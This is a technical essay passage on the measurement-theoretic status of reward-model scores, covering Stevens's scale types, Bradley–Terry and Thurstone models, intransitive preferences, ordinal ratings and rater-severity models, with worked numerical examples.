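Bennett (1954), in *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, replied that the quarrel was about high and low numbers, which have nothing to do with identifying players. Greek letters on the shirts would have identified the players just as well, and nobody could have calculated a mean. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, go further, arguing that the numbers are nominal only with respect to the players, while the statistician draws a conclusion about the machine. In their view, the mean lies on an interval scale as a measure of how far the machine is biased towards low or high numbers, so the statistician has obeyed Stevens's rule.

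This disposes of Lord's story as a counterexample, but it also means that the same shirt numbers are nominal for one question and interval for another, so nobody can determine their type before knowing the question. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, use this point against Stevens. At a reception, guests received raffle tickets numbered from 1 in order of arrival, and ticket 126 won. One guest used the number as a label when she checked whether she held the winning ticket, then as a count when she remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. One of the two statisticians, who held ticket 56, used only the order of the numbers to conclude that he had arrived too early.

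Velleman and Wilkinson also object that the rules don't work in practice, since forbidden statistics have often led to useful discoveries. They cite the statistician John Tukey, who argued that a slightly miscalibrated interval scale does not become merely ordinal, and that treating it as ordinal would waste much of its information. Yet they accept that a conclusion may require a certain type of scale, and recommend checking afterwards whether the data can plausibly provide it. The remaining disagreement is largely about when to check. Robinson (1965) had already blamed much of the criticism of Stevens on a lack of clarity in his position.

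A calculation that is not "permissible" for a scale can still be carried out, and its result can be true. Anyone may average 1, 2 and 12 to get 5, and group 1 does have the higher mean in the original numbering. Suppes and Zinnes similarly point out that the statement about a temperature ratio of 1.10 becomes definite and true if we add "in Fahrenheit", though it describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. The mistake is to drop the qualification and conclude that group 1 is better on average. If the scores are ordinal, this conclusion depends on the numbering.

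If the mean reward score in a training run jumps overnight, an engineer might suspect that a colleague has replaced the reward model. This inference is as sound as the one about the vending machine, whatever type of scale the scores have, because it is about where the numbers came from. Inferring from the same jump that the responses have improved is sound only if the scores represent quality in a way that makes their means comparable. Even when the arithmetic is correct, a developer who keeps whichever group has the higher mean will keep group 1 under one numbering and group 2 under another.

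A conclusion can pass the test and still be irrelevant. Velleman and Wilkinson recall Norman Anderson's argument that we can measure the same process by its duration or its speed, and get different statistical results. Suppose one cyclist rides two separate kilometres in 2 and 6 minutes, and another rides them in 3 and 4. The second has the shorter mean time, 3.5 minutes against 4. But the first has the higher mean speed, 20 kilometres per hour (from 30 and 10) against 17.5 (from 20 and 15). Both comparisons hold in any units, so the theory of scales doesn't determine which cyclist was faster on average. We have to decide whether time or speed matters. Comparing mean reward scores and comparing mean worth parameters can give opposite results in the same way.

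### Between ordinal and interval

The table also has gaps between its rows, because we often know more than the order of a set of objects but less than the exact ratios of the differences between them. Suppes and Zinnes describe *hyperordinal* scales, which fix the order of both the values and the differences between them. On such a scale we may replace 1, 2, 4 and 8 with 1, 2, 5 and 15, because the differences stay in the same order.

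The freedom this leaves depends on the number of objects. With three objects numbered 1, 1.5 and 3, we can hold the first two numbers fixed and give the third any value above 2. Suppes and Zinnes note that with 20 or more objects and no extreme gaps, the numbers can come close to an interval scale. Statements that are meaningful on an interval scale then have approximate versions, with a margin of error.

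Larroulet Philippi argues that most researchers are in such an intermediate position. He gives the example of someone who knows that the intervals on a scale are unequal, but also that none is three or more times as large as another. This knowledge can be enough to justify a comparison of means. On Mohs's scale, a group of two minerals with hardness 1 and 5 has a mean of 3, and a group of two minerals with hardness 2 has a mean of 2. If we know only the order, we may renumber the five levels as 0, 10, 11, 12 and 13, which reverses the comparison by changing the means to 6.5 and 10. But if no step is three or more times as large as another, the three steps from level 2 to level 5 together always exceed the step from level 1 to level 2, so the first group always has the higher mean. Even in a case near the limit, with levels at 0, 2.9, 3.9, 4.9 and 5.9, the first group's mean is 2.95 and the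 second's is 2.9.

He also questions whether a purely ordinal scale coherently describes what a researcher knows. A ban on learning anything from averages would make sense for someone certain that the intervals are too unequal for averages to carry any information. But that certainty is a strong belief about the intervals, and an ordinal scale is supposed to reflect ignorance of them.

His argument lowers the standard of proof for using averages but still requires evidence. Any limit on how unequal the intervals are must come from knowledge about the objects, such as the physics of minerals, because the numbers 1 to 5 are evenly spaced no matter how unequal the underlying intervals are.

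## The scale of a Bradley–Terry reward score

In the Bradley–Terry model, reward scores represent how likely a judge is to prefer one response to another on the same prompt. Two sets of scores are therefore equally legitimate if they imply the same probability for every such pair of responses.

### What the probabilities fix

The gap between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers one to the other, so each probability corresponds to exactly one gap. Suppose that two sets of scores, r and s, imply the same probabilities for all pairs of responses to one prompt. Their gaps must then be equal, so s(A) − s(B) = r(A) − r(B), and therefore s(A) − r(A) = s(B) − r(B). The difference between s and r is thus the same constant b for every response, which means s = r + b. Conversely, adding a constant to every score changes no gap and therefore no probability. The admissible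 transformations for one prompt are exactly the shifts x → x + b, so the scores form a difference scale.

Adding b to every score multiplies each worth parameter by e^b, because e^(r + b) = e^b × e^r. Worth parameters are therefore on a ratio scale. The three medical answers have worths of about 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37. If we multiplied all three by ten, A would still have about 4.5 times the worth of B. Doubling the scores isn't admissible, because the gap of 1.5 between A and B would become 3.0 and the predicted share of judges who prefer A would rise from 82 to 95 per cent.

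The formula that turns score gaps into probabilities sets the unit. The Elo scale in chess, in its usual logistic form, uses the same curve with a different unit. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of reward score equals about 174 Elo points. If we let the formula change along with the scores, we can choose the unit as freely as the zero point, and the scores form an interval scale.

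With several prompts, each prompt can have its own zero point. The training loss contains only gaps between responses to the same prompt, so it stays the same if we replace r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) is any number that depends on the prompt alone. Subtracting 4 from the three poem scores is therefore admissible even if we leave the medical scores alone. The unit is common to all prompts because the same σ applies everywhere. A gap of 1.5 means an 82 per cent predicted probability that the higher-scored response is preferred, for poems as well as for medical answers.

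Liu, Shi and Sun advise engineers either to impose a normalisation on a reward model or to interpret it only through the comparisons it implies. A single normalisation has limited effect: OpenAI shifted all of InstructGPT's reward scores by the same constant, which fixed their overall level but left the offsets between prompts undetermined.

The derivation also assumes that we know a probability for every pair of responses, or at least for a chain of pairs that links them all. If judges compare A with B and C with D, but never compare either of the first two with either of the last two, the scores in each pair can shift by a different constant, even on one prompt. Many datasets have only two responses per prompt, so the judgements on each prompt only tell us about the difference between those two scores.

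### Odds that multiply

The Bradley–Terry model can match any single preference probability with some score gap, but it can't always match three at once. The gap from A to C must equal the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. These gaps are log-odds, so adding them multiplies the odds. If 75 per cent of judges prefer A to B, the odds are 3 to 1. If 75 per cent also prefer B to C, the odds of A over C must be 9 to 1, which is 90 per cent. If only 80 per cent prefer A to C, no scores fit all three results.

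In general, every trio of responses has to satisfy

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C).

Passing this *odds-product test* is also sufficient for Bradley–Terry scores to exist, provided that no probability is 0 or 1. To construct the scores, we pick one response as a reference and score every other response by the log-odds that judges prefer it to the reference. If all trios pass, the gaps between these scores reproduce all the remaining probabilities.

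Luce's 1959 choice rule gives one reason to expect odds to multiply. Under this rule, a person picks each option from a set with a probability proportional to its worth. If judges are offered all three medical answers at once, they should choose A about 79 per cent of the time, B 18 per cent and C 4 per cent. The odds of A against B are still 4.5 to 1, the same as when C is not offered.

Luce's rule has a well-known problem with duplicates. Suppose we offer A, B and a copy of A with one comma moved. Under the rule, B's share falls from the 18 per cent it gets against A alone to 10 per cent. But anyone who prefers B to A would presumably prefer it to the copy too, so B should keep its 18 per cent. The Bradley–Terry model still fits the pairs in this example, because the copy ties with A and does as well as A against B, so the three pairs pass the odds-product test. The model can therefore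 be right about pairs even where Luce's rule is wrong about larger sets.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, list the other assumptions needed for the formula to describe annotators. They assume that each response has a fixed true utility, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to each utility and picks the response with the higher total. The same annotator therefore always makes the same choice, and the randomness comes from which annotator we draw. They also assume that the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution with the same spread for every pair. This holds if, for example, the biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve used to model extreme values.

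The last assumption is the least natural. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone instead assumed that the difference between the biases follows a normal distribution. The probability that a judge prefers A is then Φ(r(A) − r(B)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A preference of 75 per cent corresponds to a gap of 0.674. Two such gaps add up to 1.349, which corresponds to a preference of about 91 per cent, compared with 90 per cent under Bradley–Terry.

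Data can therefore distinguish the two models in principle, but even if we knew the two 75 per cent figures exactly, we would need nearly 3,000 judgements of A against C before the predictions lay two standard errors apart. The predicted odds differ more over larger gaps. After four steps of 75 per cent, they are 81 to 1 under Bradley–Terry and about 286 to 1 under Thurstone's model.

If the compared pairs form a chain, with no three responses all compared with one another, the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone curves both fit the data perfectly, but the relative sizes of the gaps between scores depend on which curve we choose. Suppose 60 per cent of judges prefer A to B, 90 per cent prefer B to C, and nobody has compared A with C. The second gap is 5.4 times the first under Bradley–Terry and slightly less, 5.1 times, under Thurstone's model.

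### Intervals without a chosen curve

In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), the economist Gérard Debreu removed the need to choose a curve. He gave conditions under which options can be assigned utilities whose differences have the same order as the choice probabilities. His main condition is that if people prefer A to B at least as often as they prefer C to D, then they must prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer B to D. This condition holds whenever larger differences in a utility u go with higher probabilities, because u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D) can be rearranged as u(A) − u(C) ≥ u(B) − u(D).

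Debreu also assumed that the options leave no gaps in the probabilities. If one option beats D 60 per cent of the time and another beats it 80 per cent of the time, then for any percentage in between, some option must beat D exactly that often. Under both conditions, there is a utility whose differences have the same order as the probabilities. It is unique except for its unit and zero point, so it is an interval scale. When we ordered differences directly, judges had to say which of two improvements was larger. Here they only choose between options, and we compare how often they make each choice.

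The condition can fail. Suppose judges prefer A to B 75 per cent of the time, C to D 70 per cent, A to C 60 per cent and B to D 65 per cent. Because A beats B more often than C beats D, the condition requires A to beat C at least as often as B beats D, but A beats C less often. So no increasing function of utility differences could produce these four probabilities. Unanimity also breaks the condition. If every judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, all three probabilities are 1, although the utility difference between A and C must be larger than the difference between A and B or between B and C.

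Debreu's result went against the usual view among economists that choices reveal only an order of preference. That view dates from the early twentieth century, when economists found that they could derive the essentials of demand theory from the order alone. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) examine how the philosopher Patrick Suppes departed from it, and conclude by cautiously defending utilities that are based on choices but still have meaningful differences. One can accept Debreu's theorem and still doubt that such a difference measures how much better one response is than another.

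### Why inconsistent judges are informative

These derivations rely on judges who don't all choose the same way. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out how much various kinds of judgement can tell us about a reward when an agent acts over many steps and earns a return. For each kind, they identify the reward functions that we couldn't tell apart even with unlimited data.

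| What judges compare | How they choose | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Complete runs | Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the returns | one constant added to all returns |
| Any fragments of runs | Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the returns | nothing, for steps that can occur |
| Any fragments of runs | always the higher return | at least the unit of reward; in some environments, any increasing change that keeps 0 at 0 |
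| Lotteries over complete runs | always the higher expected return | the unit of the returns and one constant |

For complete runs, different rewards for individual steps can also produce the same returns, through a change called potential shaping. Otherwise, the first row matches the derivation for a single prompt. The row leaves only one constant because judges may compare runs that begin in different states. In language-model training, the prompt acts as the starting state, and judges compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own constant. Comparing fragments removes the constant because a judge may compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0 by definition. Nothing similarly fixes a reward model's score for an empty answer at 0.

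We can learn more about rewards from a judge who sometimes errs than from one who never does, provided the errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. If a judge always picks the better answer, we learn that A is better than B, but if the judge picks A 82 per cent of the time, we also learn that A's score is 1.5 higher. Error-free choices can reveal a little more than the order when rewards add up over steps. For example, if a judge prefers two steps with a small reward each to one step with a large reward, the large reward must be less than twice the small one. But Skalse and colleagues find that error-free comparisons still aren't enough to identify the best policy when outcomes involve chance, because the best policy then depends on average rewards.

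Choices between lotteries can show how far apart a judge values different answers, even if the judge makes no errors. Suppose we offer a judge either medical answer B for certain or a coin toss between A and C. If A, B and C score 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the coin toss has an expected score of 0.5, so a judge who maximises the expected score is indifferent. If the judge prefers B, then B lies above the midpoint of A and C on that judge's scale. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that enough choices of this kind determine a utility scale except for its unit and zero point. Ordinary preference data contains no lotteries, so engineers infer the distances between answers from judges' errors.

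To learn more than the order of the answers from judges' comparisons, we need to know how the judges' errors arise. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result for noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If judges picked the worse answer one time in ten no matter how far apart the two answers were, we would learn only the order.

Even a mild departure from the Bradley–Terry rule distorts the intervals between scores. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) models a chooser who picks at random with some probability and otherwise follows the rule. If that probability is one in five, true gaps of 1.5 and 3.0 lead the chooser to pick the higher-scoring response about 75 and 86 per cent of the time. Fitting the plain Bradley–Terry model to these frequencies gives gaps of about 1.12 and 1.83. The second gap is therefore about 1.6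 times the first in the fitted scores, instead of twice.

### Pairs with a single judgement

The discussion so far concerns probabilities, but a preference dataset contains choices. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), the published version of Sun, Shen and Ton's work, contrasts reward modelling with the public "arena" in which people vote between the answers of rival chatbots. The arena had 130 models and more than 1.7 million votes, so each model took part in over 26,000 contests on average. A reward model's training set typically contains each response once, so N responses give only N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random comparisons requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N.

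We can't estimate a gap from one judgement of one pair. If the judge chose A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Finite gaps come from pooling judgements of different pairs that the reward model represents similarly. Suppose a dataset contains 100 pairs in which one answer cites a source and the other doesn't, and the answers are otherwise similar. If judges chose the answer with the source 75 times, the model can learn that citing a source adds log 3, or about 1.10, to the score, even though each pair was judged only once.

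This step assumes that the same share of judges would want a source in every pair. The 75 per cent might instead come from 50 pairs on medical questions, where 95 per cent of judges would want a source, and 50 pairs on cookery, where 55 per cent would. The true gaps are then 2.94 and 0.20. A reward model that doesn't distinguish the two topics gives every pair a gap of 1.10, which is too small for the medical pairs and too large for the cookery pairs.

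Sun and colleagues prove that pooling can recover the true reward up to an additive constant. They assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. As the number of comparisons grows, the predicted probabilities of a suitable neural network then approach the true probabilities, and the gaps between its scores approach the true gaps in reward.

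The theorem shows that the method allows a network to find the intervals, but it assumes that the premises about annotators hold. The single constant also depends on a generous assumption, that annotators may compare responses to different prompts. If they compare only responses to the same prompt, any relation the network finds between the zero points of two prompts comes from its tendency to extend patterns smoothly, not from the annotators' judgements.

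Sun and colleagues' bound on the error in a reward gap also grows as the probability nears 0 or 1. If the network overestimates a probability of 50 per cent by half a percentage point, the gap is too large by about 0.02. At 99 per cent, the same overestimate makes the gap too large by about 0.7. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare responses that are fairly close in reward. The largest gaps between a reward model's scores are the least reliable for the same reason.

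They also argue that engineers don't need intervals if the aim is to pick good responses. The learned scores only have to put responses in the same order as the true reward, which they call *order consistency*. Any increasing transformation preserves that order, so the target is an ordinal scale. This also allows simpler training. An engineer can take each response separately, train an ordinary classifier to predict whether it won its comparison, and use the log-odds of winning as the score. They found this a workable alternative to the Bradley–Terry model in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets.

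The classifier's log-odds for a response depend on which other responses it is compared with. If each of the three poems in the running example is compared with the other two equally often, the gap from A to B is 2.0 times the gap from B to C, as in the original scores. If we add a fourth poem that loses almost every comparison, the ratio rises to 2.6. This doesn't affect best-of-n selection among the first three poems, because their order stays the same, but it can affect training that averages scores, because averages also depend on the gaps between scores.

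Sun and colleagues also prove that, if annotators rarely err, a model whose ordering matches nearly all annotations will match the true order for nearly all pairs. This holds only if the model matches more than 85 per cent of the annotations. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. If two contractors choose independently on the same pair, even a perfect predictor would match a single contractor's choice at most 84 per cent of the time at that rate of agreement, so the theorem doesn't guarantee even the order for data this noisy.

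Gaps can also come from how engineers collect the pairs. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study a common method in which a language model writes N responses and a judge picks the best as the chosen one. They assume that the judge never errs, so the gaps can't come from disagreement among judges. In the easiest version to analyse, the rejected response is a new sample from the same language model. It is sometimes better than the chosen one, so the data contains pairs that contradict the judge.

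Suppose the language model writes answers A, B and C equally often and the judge ranks them in that order. With N = 2, the best of the draw is A five times in nine, B three times and C once. Among the pairs that contain A and B, A is chosen in five out of eight, so the fitted gap between their scores is log(5/3), or 0.51. The gap from B to C is log 3, or 1.10. With N = 4, the same calculation gives gaps of 1.47 and 2.71. Drawing four responses instead of two more than doubles both gaps, even though the answers, the judge and the order of the scores stay the same. In general, a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of how often it is chosen to how often the model writes it, plus a free constant for each prompt.

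In practice, engineers usually take the rejected response from the same N candidates, at random or by choosing the worst. No pair then contradicts the judge, so the loss keeps falling however large the gaps between scores grow. Only the reward model's capacity or the length of its training limits the gaps. Pukdee and colleagues show that, if the scores must stay within bounds, the gaps approach those of the simpler version as N grows.

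### Preferences that no score fits

Human judges disagree, but rarely in the way the Bradley–Terry model requires. Suppose half the judges see a gap of 2 between A and B and another of 2 between B and C, while the other half see no difference between any of the answers. Each half follows the model exactly. When we pool their judgments, 69 per cent prefer A to B, 69 per cent prefer B to C, and 74 per cent prefer A to C. The last figure should be 83 per cent by the odds-product test.

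A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three pairs gives a compromise gap of 0.63 at each step. It predicts 65 per cent for each adjacent pair, where the true figure is 69, and 78 per cent for the outer pair, where the true figure is 74. These errors are modest and the order is right, but the gap of 0.63 does not describe either group. Detecting the violation at two standard errors would take about 190 judgements of each of the three pairs, and most pairs receive only one.

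Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, analyse the more serious case in which pooled preferences form a cycle. Suppose one judge ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each of these preferences has log-odds of log 2, so their *cycle sum* is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. Differences between scores always add up to 0 around a cycle, so no scores can reproduce these preferences exactly. Checking whether the cycle sum is 0 is the odds-product test in logarithms. A reward model fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts 50 per cent for every pair.

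Dong and colleagues show that a reward model's loss above the best possible has two parts. The first arises because the model's embedding treats different responses as the same, and it shrinks as the embedding gets richer. The second arises because no single score fits the preferences among responses the embedding distinguishes. It tends to grow as the embedding gets richer and exposes more conflicts. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot dialogues, both parts followed this pattern, and the total was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size.

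The experiments used small text encoders rather than the large language models behind current reward models, so they don't show how much large systems lose. A loss of this kind also doesn't prove that the preferences are circular. The pooled judges who see gaps of 2 and 0 also produce a nonzero cycle sum, although a clear majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with at least three labellers, the probability of a cycle in their majority votes approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. If three labellers rank three responses at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6 per cent, give a cycle. But nine responses contain 84 trios, and any of them could form a cycle.

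The theorem also covers labellers drawn from a population that follows Luce's model. In the standard form of that model, the population's probabilities pass the odds-product test, and cycles appear only because the sample of labellers is small. A cycle among three people's votes is therefore weak evidence against a common score.

Circles might also occur within one person's judgements. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says they arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, a judge might pick the clearer answer unless the other is much more accurate. Suppose A is the clearest and least accurate answer, C is the least clear and most accurate, and B is in between on both. The judge prefers A to B and B to C for clarity, but C to A because C is much more accurate. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported choices of this type among gambles. In 2011 Michel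 Regenwetter and colleagues argued that most such data fit people whose preferences are consistent at any moment but vary over time.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* similarly describes language models' choices as a mixture of several Bradley–Terry orderings, each internally consistent. This matters for reward scores because language models now often replace human judges. A statistician could instead keep a single score and model the circular part of the preferences separately, as in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026).

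Pairwise data may not be enough to show which description is right. If half of the judges prefer A to B, all the judges may be undecided, or they may be split into two opposed camps. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify the types of judge who made them, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses. InstructGPT's contractors produced such rankings, but the loss function used them only as separate pairs.

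## Scores from ratings and rubrics

A comparison shows which of two answers a judge prefers, but we have to infer the size of the difference from how often judges agree. Developers can also ask judges directly how good an answer is, or how much better it is than another. Judges may rate an answer from 1 to 5, mark a preference as "slightly better" or "much better", or award points from a *rubric*, a list of things that a good answer should contain. The judge is often a language model told to reply with a number.

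A judge who rates two answers can report that both are bad by giving each a 1. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge who compares the two answers has no way to report this.

### The steps between labels

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had language models rate factual answers on a typical five-point scale. A 1 stood for a clear falsehood, 2 for a mostly inaccurate answer, 3 for a partially truthful one, 4 for a truthful answer with a minor imprecision and 5 for a fully truthful answer. These descriptions are in order, but the step from 2 to 3 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Someone who thinks a minor imprecision does little harm might reasonably number the top label 4.4 instead of 5.

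| | Ratings | Mean, top label = 5 | Mean, top label = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot P | 5, 5, 2 | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| Chatbot Q | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 | 3.67 |

P has the higher mean under the first numbering, but Q does under the second. The order reverses whenever the top step is less than half as large as the step from 2 to 3. As with Mohs's scale, whether we can trust the comparison depends on how unequal the steps could plausibly be.

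Rubric points are counts, so an answer that meets six criteria meets twice as many as an answer that meets three. But equal numbers of points need not mean equal quality, because one criterion for the medical question might be the correct dose and another a polite opening. A developer can make the dose worth five points, but this weight is the developer's own judgement of how the two merits compare, and a different weight could change the order of the answers.

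### Thresholds on a latent score

Instead of choosing the spacing of the labels, we can estimate it. The *ordered-category model* assumes that each answer has a latent score s, a position on a continuous scale that we can't observe. Thresholds divide this scale into intervals, one for each label, and they need not be equally spaced. Five labels need four thresholds, ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃ < ζ₄. When a judge rates an answer, a random error is added to s, and the judge gives the label of the interval in which the result falls. If the errors follow a logistic distribution,

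P(rating ≤ k) = σ(ζₖ − s),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of label k is the probability of a rating of at most k, minus the probability of a rating of at most k − 1.

Suppose the thresholds are −2, −1, 1 and 3, so the interval for label 2 is half as wide as the intervals for labels 3 and 4. For an answer with s = 0.5, the probability of a rating of at most 2 is σ(−1.5), or about 0.18, and the probability of a rating of at most 3 is σ(0.5), or about 0.62. The probability of a 3 is therefore about 0.44. The table gives rounded results for four latent scores.

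| Latent score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 11% | 44% | 30% | 8% | 3.20 |
| 1.5 | 3% | 5% | 30% | 44% | 18% | 3.70 |
| 3.5 | 0% | 1% | 6% | 30% | 62% | 4.53 |
| 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 15% | 82% | 4.78 |

Raising the latent score from 0.5 to 1.5 adds 0.5 to the mean rating, but raising it from 3.5 to 4.5 adds only 0.25, because most ratings are already at the top of the scale. The same difference in mean rating therefore reflects a larger difference in latent score near the top than lower down.

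The model is testable because it requires the difference in log-odds between two answers to be the same at every threshold. The log-odds of a rating above k are s − ζₖ, so subtracting one answer's log-odds from another's cancels ζₖ and leaves the difference between their latent scores. For the first two answers in the table, the log-odds are −0.5 and 0.5 for a rating above 3, and −2.5 and −1.5 for a rating above 4, a difference of 1 in both cases. If real ratings gave a difference of 1 at one threshold and 3 at another, no latent scores would fit them.

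If the model holds, we can add the same constant to all latent scores and thresholds without changing its predictions, but the spread of the judges' errors fixes the unit. Like Bradley–Terry scores, the latent scores then form a difference scale and depend on the judges being inconsistent in the way the model describes.

### Graded preferences

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply this model to pairs of responses. The latent quantity is the gap between two reward scores, and thresholds divide it into seven levels, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together. In the version that worked best, the thresholds are symmetric, so a preference for A over B needs a gap of the same size as an equally strong preference for B over A.

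Earlier methods fixed the spacing by hand instead of getting it from the annotators. One of Meta's experiments for Llama 2 used equally spaced margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four degrees of preference. Another method treats the four degrees as probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 that the chosen response is better. The loss is then lowest at score gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, so the step between the two strongest labels is two and a half times the step between the two weakest.

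Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two public datasets. On 448 held-out pairs from one of the datasets, their best method predicted the exact level 29.7 per cent of the time and came within one level 72.5 per cent of the time. The best reward model trained with one of the older losses, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached 16.1 and 48.7 per cent. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the symmetric version had the highest average in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, and one of the older losses had the highest in the other three.

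The size of the method's unit also depends partly on a training setting. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair falls in the right interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. They add a penalty on large thresholds to stop this growth, and the strength of the penalty helps determine how large a gap of 1 is. This complicates one of their main results. When their model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the wrong response led by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which they interpret as far fewer confident mistakes. But the two figures are comparable only if a gap of 1 means the same in both models, and a penalty that shrinks the thresholds would tend to shrink the gaps too. Dividing each figure by the typical gap in the same model would remove the unit.

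A graded label can indicate how many people would prefer a response, rather than how strongly they would prefer it. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of people would prefer the response. The labels then become estimates of a probability, and the only assumption is that these estimates are right on average. They compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and the average was one pound off. But if two poems differ only in a corrected comma, nearly everyone will prefer the corrected one, though only slightly. Under the proposed guideline, the annotator should mark it as "better", the label for unanimous preference. If annotators aren't told whether to rate agreement or strength of preference, their labels will probably mix the two.

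### Ratings or comparisons as training data

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) compared ratings with preferences on the same prompts and responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated each response on a five-point scale, then chose one of two responses and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. At least three people judged nearly every pair. The researchers removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no preference on average, which left 7,118. They trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench.

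| Training data and loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, loss with a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with the scaled loss | 93.7 |

The squared-error loss pulls each prediction towards the average rating, so it depends on the numbers we assign to the labels. A response that half the judges rate 0 and half rate 4 gets the same target as one that everybody rates 2.

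The *scaled loss*, which this work introduced, multiplies the ordinary loss for a pair by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, so a "much better" pair counts as much as three "slightly better" pairs. Suppose there are five similar pairs, each with one answer that cites a source and one that doesn't. In four of them the annotators slightly prefer the answer with the source, and in the fifth they find the other answer much better. The ordinary loss fits a score gap of log(4/1), or 1.39, in favour of citing a source. The scaled loss fits log(4/3), or 0.29. If "much better" counted five times, the gap would be log(4/5), or −0.22, and the reward model would score answers without a source higher. With the scaled loss, a gap no longer gives the odds of being preferred. It depends on both how many annotators prefer a response and how strongly they prefer it, and the developer chooses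 how much weight each level of strength gets.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses the strength of the preferences. Combining the formats still helped, probably because they contain different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases, so a single rating covers noticeable differences in quality. Preference strength correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two ratings, but this does not establish that the steps on the scale are equal, because it pools differences from all parts of the scale. A better test would compare the strength of preference between responses rated 1 and 2 with that between responses rated 3 and 4.

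RewardBench scores can't settle this because they depend only on the order of a model's scores, so any increasing renumbering leaves them unchanged. They also depend little on the exact grades in the training data. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted between a quarter and all of their training labels by one level, average RewardBench accuracy stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels.

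Predicting the grades themselves is a harder test. A model that does it well has learned something about the strength of preferences as well as their direction, but even perfect predictions wouldn't determine how the scores should be spaced. The exponentials of the latent scores and thresholds can express the same probabilities for every label, just as worth parameters express the same odds as Bradley–Terry scores. Latent scores of 0, 1 and 2 are equally spaced, but their exponentials are 1, 2.7 and 7.4. We get equal steps in s only by assuming that a judge's errors add to the score instead of multiplying it.

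### Strict judges and difficult items

The ordered-category model as described so far applies the same thresholds to every judge and every question. Some judges are stricter than others, though, and some rubric items are harder to satisfy. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch developed a family of models that separate these influences from the quality of the thing judged. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a version for several raters:

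log [P(option k) / P(option k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ.

Here θ is the score of the thing judged, δ is the difficulty of the item, α is the severity of the rater and τₖ is the threshold between two neighbouring options. Suppose θ is 1.0, δ is 0.5 and τₖ is 0. When choosing between these two options, a lenient rater (α = −0.5) picks the higher one 73 per cent of the time, and a strict rater (α = 0.5) picks it 50 per cent of the time. A plain average of the ratings would therefore tend to be higher for answers that happened to be given to the lenient rater.

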